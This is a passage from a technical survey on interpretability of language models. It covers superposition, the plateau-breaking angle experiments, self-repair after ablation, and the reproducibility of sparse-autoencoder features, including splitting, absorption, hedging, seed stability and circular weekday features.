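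A single neuron can detect whether both features in a pair are active, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take about 500,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair gives approximately the right answer for that pair. The network needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, and the error is small because the other features in those subsets are rarely active.

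These errors pass to the next layer and may grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.02 that doubled at every layer would exceed 1 after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer between each pair of computing layers, and proved that a network built this way can carry out long computations on many more features than it has dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the resources such computation needs.

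Error correction has to remove interference without removing the features themselves. Suppose a layer erases any change of less than 0.5 in a feature's reading. The layer keeps a disturbance of length 0.6 along one feature's direction. A disturbance of the same length halfway between two perpendicular feature directions changes each reading by only 0.42, so the layer erases both changes. A network with this kind of error correction should therefore be more sensitive along feature directions than along mixtures of them.

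The proofs show that such networks can exist, but not that training produces them. They assume that features are sparse and either on or off. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear read-out can recover every pairwise combination of features even from a wide layer with random weights. Finding a feature with a read-out therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Disturbing a direction and measuring the response tests more directly whether the network uses that direction.

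### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models respond differently to feature directions and their mixtures. They took the activation a of a prompt's last token at layer 2 and rotated it by an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. The rotation keeps the length of the activation constant, so a change in length cannot explain the response. They ran the rest of the model and measured the median distance that the activation at the second-to-last layer moved across 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

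They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone. For each mixture, they calculated

x = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α sin φ / sin α₂

and fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

to the results. This curve, called a superellipse, is a circle when p = 2 and approaches a square as p increases.

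If the exponent is 2, the network cannot respond more strongly to each of two features than to mixtures of them. The response depends on w₁u² + w₂v², where u and v are the amounts of disturbance along the two feature directions and w₁ and w₂ are the network's sensitivities to them. For a disturbance of length 1, u² + v² = 1, so this sum is a weighted average of w₁ and w₂. A mixture therefore has at least as much effect as the weaker direction alone. If the sensitivities are equal, every direction in the plane has the same effect. With more directions, a sum of squares still has at most as many separate axes as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot single out the much larger number of features in superposition.

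When p is above 2 and the sensitivities are equal, uᵖ + vᵖ is less than 1 for every mixture of length 1. Breaking the plateau therefore takes a larger disturbance along a mixture than along either direction alone, as error correction predicts.

The size of this difference is easy to calculate when both directions have the same plateau-breaking angle. For an even mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), so sin α must be larger than for either direction alone by a factor of

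2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.4, this is 1.06, so the mixture must go about 6% further. If either direction alone breaks the plateau at 20°, the even mixture breaks it at about 21.2°. If the two thresholds were completely independent, p would be infinite and the mixture would break the plateau at about 28.9°.

### Results for different directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used contrastive directions as their main candidates for features. They built these the same way as the difference vectors used for steering. For gender, they compared sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The fitted exponent was 2.40 for the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B.

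They also tested SAE decoder directions and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. For comparison, they used random directions, principal components (PCA) of the activations, and average differences between randomly paired activations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column is calculated from the median exponent with the formula above.

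| Direction type | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra disturbance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

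The random differences are the strictest control because they vary in the same ways as real activations but have no concept in common. Their exponents are close to 2. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the typical exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across different layers, texts and response measures. The evidence for SAE features is narrower, because it comes from only the 33 most active latents of one SAE, and these may not be typical of the SAE's other latents.

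Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a small error-correcting network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features, whose true directions they knew. The exponents were between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. The true features of language models may therefore have higher exponents than the measured ones. However, the small network had only two layers and an unusual activation function, so the similarity between its exponents and those measured in language models is weak evidence for this.

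Even with an exponent of 2.4, disturbances to different features largely share one threshold. If a disturbance along one direction has already reached 80% of that direction's threshold, a second, perpendicular direction needs only about 69% of its usual disturbance to break the plateau. It would need 60% if the exponent were 2, and 100% if the thresholds were independent.

Plateaus and exponents above 2 may have causes other than error correction. A network that predicts text well should give similar outputs for similar activations, whether or not it uses superposition, and should respond most to the directions it reads information from. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that later layers may move unusual activations back towards the region where natural ones lie, without treating particular feature directions specially. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with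 the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature.

### Synthetic activations

Even if the network responds strongly to individual SAE directions, an arbitrary combination of them may not behave like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in 2024 by building synthetic activations for GPT-2 Small. In one version, they replaced each active SAE feature with another that was active about equally often, keeping the original feature's strength. In a more structured version, they also matched each feature's overlap with the strongest one.

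Giglemiani and colleagues first moved real activations towards different targets in steps of length 0.5 and recorded when the final activation changed fastest. On average, this happened after 41 steps towards other real activations, 43 towards structured synthetic ones, 50 towards simpler synthetic ones and 52 towards random points. The structured targets were closer to the starting points than the simpler ones, so the step counts may overstate how much more realistic matching the overlaps made the synthetic activations. As a fraction of the distance to the target, the change was fastest at 52% for real activations, 56% for the structured ones and 57% for the simpler ones.

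They then started from each kind of activation and moved towards random points. The plateaus around real activations were the flattest. Those around the structured synthetic activations were no flatter than those around random points, and those around the simpler synthetic activations were the steepest. Further tests suggested that SAE reconstruction error contributed little to the difference.

The later results of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are compatible with this, because a network can be especially sensitive to individual SAE directions without having a plateau around every sum of them. Real activations contain features that tend to occur together, and Giglemiani and colleagues did not try to reproduce those combinations. A list of separately meaningful features may therefore leave out the relationships between features that make an activation normal for the network.

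### Self-repair after ablation

Disturbing a feature can also change what later components contribute. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in a language model and found that a later attention layer appeared to take over its function. The Hydra effect is also called self-repair.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with the result of ablating it. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the model's score for the correct token. If an attention head directly adds 2 to this score but ablating it lowers the score by only 1.2, other changes have made up the missing 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect.

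Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into parts. Their prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They ablated heads that find the right name and measured the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The fall in the margin is

H = D − R − B − N

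where D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R comes from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, and that suppress it less after the ablation. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, these three terms made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

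Self-repair was weaker in larger models. Removing a direct contribution of 0.5 raised the margin by about 0.05 in Pythia-410M but lowered it by about 0.38 in Pythia-12B. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the margin in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so there is less suppression to release.

A small net response can hide important changes. In a separate test on Pythia-12B, the other attention heads had a net response of only 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from responding, the margin fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. All these results come from one task with fixed sentence patterns, and from attention heads rather than SAE features.

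Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with unrelated disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed rather than on the disturbance's size.

### Constant opposition and true backups

Self-repair can appear even when no component changes its role after an ablation. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a score, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the feature adds. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the score falls by 1.2 instead of 2, and the neuron appears to have repaired the other 0.8. If the neuron responds linearly, it creates no interaction between features, and the effect of ablating this feature together with another can still equal the sum of their separate effects.

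Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They gradually changed these neurons' activations from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of other units changed.

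Of the 81 later units tested, 68 followed a straight line with a reliable slope. Fifty-two of these opposed the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate ones, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The opposition existed before any ablation, and the weights partly predicted its strength. Standard ablation methods move a neuron by different amounts on different prompts, so they produce different amounts of apparent repair.

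The straight lines are compatible with the plateaus because the experiments made different changes. Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons in the middle or later layers within their natural range, while most plateau experiments change the whole activation near the start of the network. Beyond the natural range, the units' responses levelled off. Within that range, the two core neurons in models that had two interacted somewhat, and small changes to both moved the other units by more than the sum of the separate changes. The study covers only one task in detail, with a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, so it does not show that all self-repair works this way.

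A true backup is different because it matters only after the main component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backups by ablating a known part of a circuit and looking for other components whose importance grows. This growth was positively related to measured repair in 11 of 12 further test cases. Backups break additivity, as does any pair of components that can each produce a behaviour alone.

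### Comparison with a dressed particle

Physicists call a quasiparticle a "dressed" particle because it includes the response of its surroundings. Ablating a component measures its total effect, which combines its direct effect with the responses of later components. The total effect therefore resembles the dressed particle, and the direct effect the bare one. This comparison is an inference from the two definitions, but it shows why a total effect can be useful even when it differs from the direct effect. Landau's theory also uses the properties of dressed particles without calculating those of the bare ones.

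The straight-line couplings that Ahmad and colleagues found fit the quasiparticle comparison best, because they are present before the ablation and a researcher could include them in a feature's total effect without introducing an interaction. True backups fit less well, because their response depends on what else the researcher has removed.

The residue Z always lies between 0 and 1, but the fraction of the direct effect that reaches the output can fall outside that range, so the two are not equivalent. In the tests with a direct contribution of 0.5, this fraction was about 0.76 for Pythia-12B but about −0.1 for Pythia-410M, where repair more than made up for the loss. When Gupta and colleagues held both the backup and suppressing heads at their normal outputs in Pythia-12B, removing a direct contribution of 0.85 lowered the margin by 1.02, a fraction above 1.

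### Persistence across layers

Activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that activation vectors at neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. This suggests that many features could persist across layers, but does not show that any particular feature does, because a layer could replace a few features and leave most of the vector unchanged.

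A more direct test is to add a known direction and follow it through the network. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of each addition remained along its original direction in later layers. This amount decayed exponentially, so one could define its lifetime as the number of layers it takes to fall to 1/e (about 37%) of its starting value. With a lifetime of five layers, about 5% would remain after fifteen.

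Information about an added vector can last longer than the vector itself. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had changed. At layer 3, every attention head increased its attention most to the correct sentence. In the last twelve layers, only 37% did so on average, compared with 20% by chance. But the accuracy of the model's developing answer rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. The network had turned the disturbance into information about the answer and stored it at a different token. A lifetime measured only along the original direction would leave out that information.

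In Landau's theory of Fermi liquids, quasiparticles with less energy last longer. The opposite may be true of disturbances in a network with plateaus. Later layers tend to remove small disturbances and amplify those that cross a jump, so a single decay rate would not describe both. Shinkle and Heimersheim saw this pattern in GPT-2 Large, where activations partway between those of two prompts moved away from the jump and towards one prompt or the other as they passed through the layers.

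It is also unclear whether natural features decay like added ones. A concept vector added to the activation for an unrelated sentence does not fit the rest of that activation, so later layers may remove it faster than they would remove a feature the network produced itself.

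## Whether repeated decompositions find the same features

SAEs have no counterpart to Landau's free gas, which fixes the list of excitations in advance. The nearest substitute would be a proof that only one good dictionary exists, or evidence that separate training runs consistently produce the same one.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, and that these directions differ enough for a decoder to recover their strengths. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, at widely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any dictionary of M features that describes every activation exactly, using at most K at a time, contains the same features, though possibly in a different order. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features on some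 inputs. For example, if a network had 100,000 features and used at most 50 at once, a dictionary with one fewer feature would need at least 100 at once on some inputs.

Real networks may not meet these conditions. SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, and some features imply others. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with S. For such pairs, one can move part of the general feature's contribution into the specific feature without changing the sum, so the directions are no longer unique. In that case, Peng and colleagues' theory determines only which inputs activate each feature.

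### Feature splitting

Larger SAEs often split features into finer ones, as in the earlier "scientist" example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track a token's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then adding a second latent and checking for a clear improvement. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

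A larger dictionary can store a separate direction for each common variant of a feature, which fits the variants more closely without activating more features. The network may distinguish the variants, but this splitting does not prove it. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying features, each a round cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

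### Absorption

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. One latent in a Gemma SAE seemed to track tokens that start with S, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" activated instead. That latent's direction had a small "starts with S" component, and it activated about five times as strongly on this token as the general latent usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.

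When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The drop disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

The sparsity penalty causes an SAE to switch off a general latent on some tokens where its feature is present. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1 on the token "short". Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with a total strength of 2, while a single latent that points halfway between the directions does so with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by using the combined latent for "short" and switching off the "starts with S" latent there. A description of the "starts with S" latent based on its strongest examples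 would miss this exception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. They calculated its rate by dividing the number of absorbed tokens by the number that a separately trained classifier identified correctly. Average rates reached about 35%, according to Shi and colleagues, and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The method counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent dominates, so it probably misses some absorption. Its thresholds are also chosen by hand, and the rates cover only first-letter spelling.

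### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, because representing two features badly can give a smaller error than representing one well and ignoring the other.

Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 5%, while feature 2 never occurs alone. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE with one latent and no bias has to choose a single direction. If that direction lies at an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the average squared error is

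0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents only feature 1 (θ = 0) has an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, about 0.038, at θ ≈ 13°, where the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on data with these frequencies learned about the same mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because feature 2 never makes the latent active on additional inputs.

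To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent now represents. In one example, a new latent tracked links to CSS style sheets. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

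Making an SAE larger therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by dividing the latents into nested groups and training each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. The inner groups are in effect small SAEs, so they hedge more. Giving these groups less weight in training improved several scores, but the best weight may differ from feature to feature.

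### Whether latents are the smallest units

An SAE's latents may also be combinations of simpler parts. Shi and colleagues report a test by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each direction. In similar work, a latent for "Einstein" separated into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

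The sparsity penalty could produce such combinations even if the network keeps the parts separate, since one active latent often incurs a smaller penalty than three. The second SAE also reconstructs only the directions, so it does not show which parts the network uses. Quasiparticles are composite too, so the physical comparison does not fail just because latents are composite. Different dictionaries may combine the parts differently, which is a more serious problem for the comparison.

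Leask and colleagues also inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding those with no close match in the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by about 10% in total, so the smaller SAE had missed some information as well as grouping other information differently.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder and matching by decoder pair it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Besides the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B, they found a 42% overlap between two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents. When they trained nine SAEs on that model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had convincing descriptions. One tracked abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description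 predicted its activity well. A single training run can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about.

The overlap depends strongly on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares several designs. ReLU SAEs use the penalty described earlier, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.

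| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The more reproducible ReLU SAEs explain less of the activation. In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-70M. With 64 latents active at a time, about 64% of all latents recurred in both of two other runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active and only 3% with 256. The activations had 512 dimensions, so the description was hardly sparse at 256. Most latents in the SAE with 256 active latents were also almost never active,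 but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

Training on more data helps SAEs find the same features, though perhaps not enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so SAEs can reconstruct activations nearly as well with mostly different features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

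Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on increasing amounts of data converge on the same features if the training objective has only one best set of features and training finds it. The proof does not establish a match like Landau's, because it assumes that a unique best set exists.

### Which features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces even though their individual directions differ, so these features are not simply noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because each run found the plane but divided it up differently. Features that need several dimensions could cause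 splitting and instability in this way.

Stability also depends on whether the network has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get good descriptions in automatic tests. Retraining the SAE can therefore reveal a failure even when the descriptions are convincing.

Researchers may be able to predict, without retraining, which features will recur. Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often, although they had expected isolated directions to be the most reproducible because every run would have to find them. Ranking features by this crowding alone placed a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time. Combining six measurements from one run raised this to 87%, while ranking by how often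 each feature was active gave 61%.

A feature in a crowded region might seem to recur only because another run has a similar direction. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best match, so most matches were genuine. However, all the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

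### Evidence for a common set of features

Peng and colleagues argue that much of the variation between SAEs is to be expected if a common set of features exists. Their theory predicts that a small SAE with a suitable sparsity level finds the most common features, and that larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

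The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues found examples, including a feature for words beginning with "a", which became harder to find as the SAE grew and then easier again. This pattern disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting.

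These results are stronger evidence that SAEs share a core set of features than that they find a complete list. The 4,096-latent SAEs contributed only about 3,000 persistent directions, about 2% of the size of the largest dictionary. The test does not show how many of the other latents in that dictionary would survive in a still larger SAE. Embedding models also differ from text-generating models, whose internal layers were used in most of the seed experiments.

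### Training for consistency

One remedy is to combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

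Other methods change the training of a single SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights. Others fix the order of the latents, set target frequencies for them, or train on text that the model itself generated.

Agreement between runs can be misleading if the method itself produces it. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to examples in the data. Shi and colleagues report that the runs in which these SAEs appeared very stable all started from the same initial directions, so they agreed perfectly before any training. With independent starting points, the method had no advantage in their test. Absorption and hedging can also recur in every run because they come from the training objective.

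### The same request in different forms

The active features can also change when a user presents the same request differently. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 SAEs from eight language models on 1,000 prompts. They changed the prompts by adding irrelevant context, adding a format wrapper, or making small edits to words and punctuation. For each kind of change, they selected the features that responded strongly and usually in the same direction.

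Context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than small edits in all 27 SAEs. On new variants of the same prompts, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool of strong responders. The changes are therefore systematic, but they are not necessarily SAE errors, because a wrapper is information that the network may need to represent.

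Mei and Ma then measured how the changes affected two linear safety classifiers that take SAE features as input. Twenty selected features accounted for 43% of the total size of the feature contributions to the change in the classifier's score in Gemma 3 4B, and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that works on plain prompts may fail when a few features respond to the format. The experiment did not measure the language models' answers.

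### What SAEs leave out

Even a reproducible dictionary describes only part of the activation. Shi and colleagues report measurements by Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark on SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance followed

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072. The formula levels off at 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation and may not hold for other kinds of SAE. In the more recent GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK SAEs with 64 active latents left about 11% unexplained.

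Much of an SAE's error is predictable. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance, averaged over the vector's entries, depending on the SAE. A similar formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The predictable part may contain features the SAE has not learned, along with signals that are active too often for a sparse description. The rest may partly come from the SAE itself.

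Both parts affect the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues put them back into the model separately, each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's length. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from a circuit severely disrupted it. In the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error terms. This is a share of influence, not variance, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentages above.

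The explained share is also hard to compare with the residue Z because it changes with the size and design of the SAE, whereas Z is a property of the liquid. If we treated the explained share as Z and the error as the background outside the quasiparticle peak, the formula's limit would suggest a Z of about 0.81. However, a good part of the error has a regular structure that a simple formula can predict, so some of what looks like background may be features that a better dictionary would include.

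### Matched features with no effect

A latent can match a feature's direction without ever being active when that feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. Many researchers would count a feature as found if some latent has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Bal ablated each matched latent. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert because they were never active when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert, and some inert latents matched their feature almost perfectly.

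Opposite pairs of features explain some of these cases. If two features point in opposite directions, a latent aligned with the first has a cosine similarity of −1 with the second. A matching rule that ignores the sign counts this latent as a perfect match for both, but it is active only for the first. Ablating it when the second feature is present therefore changes nothing, while steering backwards along its direction produces the second feature. Another latent may represent the second feature correctly, so the problem could lie in the matching rule rather than the SAE. Many latents in the degraded SAE were inert for a different reason. Only a few latents can be active at once, and others were selected instead.

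Bal also tested a published GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts. Only seven had a good enough match, and one of those matches was inert. Seven is too few to estimate how often matches are inert in language models. The same handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is another reason not to rely on direction alone.

### Testing for false discoveries

When researchers search thousands of latents for one related to a task, some will seem related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that have similar correlations with one another but contain no additional information about the answer. A classifier receives both the real latents and the copies. If it often gives the copies more weight than the originals, many apparent discoveries are probably false, so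 the method raises the threshold for accepting a latent.

Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the test selected 129 latents. The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for latents that are zero on many inputs.

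The paper describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations, but the test shows only that they added no detectable information about sentiment. A latent that reliably tracked dates or punctuation would also fail the test, even if the network used it for something other than sentiment.

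## Features that only make sense in groups

Separate SAE runs may disagree partly because researchers look for single directions where the network uses a plane or a curved surface. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose activations in several language models lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Describing a day's position in the plane of that circle takes two coordinates, and neither means much without the other.

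### Tests for features that cannot be split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps each relevant input to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either separable or a mixture.

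The parts are separable if they are statistically independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example. The parts form a mixture if they are never active together, as with dog breeds when each token refers to only one breed.

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Their coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, so the circle is not separable. In a mixture, the value along some direction is zero for a large share of inputs. If seven dog breeds each had their own axis, the value on any one axis would be zero for six of them, or 86% of inputs if all breeds were equally common. On the weekday circle, the points with a value of zero along a given direction lie on a straight line, which can pass through at most two of the seven weekdays,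 or 29%.

Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other, across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around any single line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

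### Moving activations around the circle

These scores describe only how activations are distributed, and a network might not use a circle that an observer can see. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions.

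To change the day inside the network, they then fitted a circle to the activations at the weekday's token, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, where no weekday lies. In Mistral, the results suggested that the angle around the circle encodes the day.

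The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts, and it transferred better to nearby layers. This is good evidence that the SAE latents as a group represented something the network uses, although no single latent did.

Finding a circle in a network does not show that the network can calculate with it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable features with several dimensions, and could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their search missed them.

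The two coordinates of the circle depend on each other, but the circle as a whole could still be nearly independent of other features. Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which each activation is a sum of a few irreducible features, and every feature has its own small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

### How SAEs divide a curved feature

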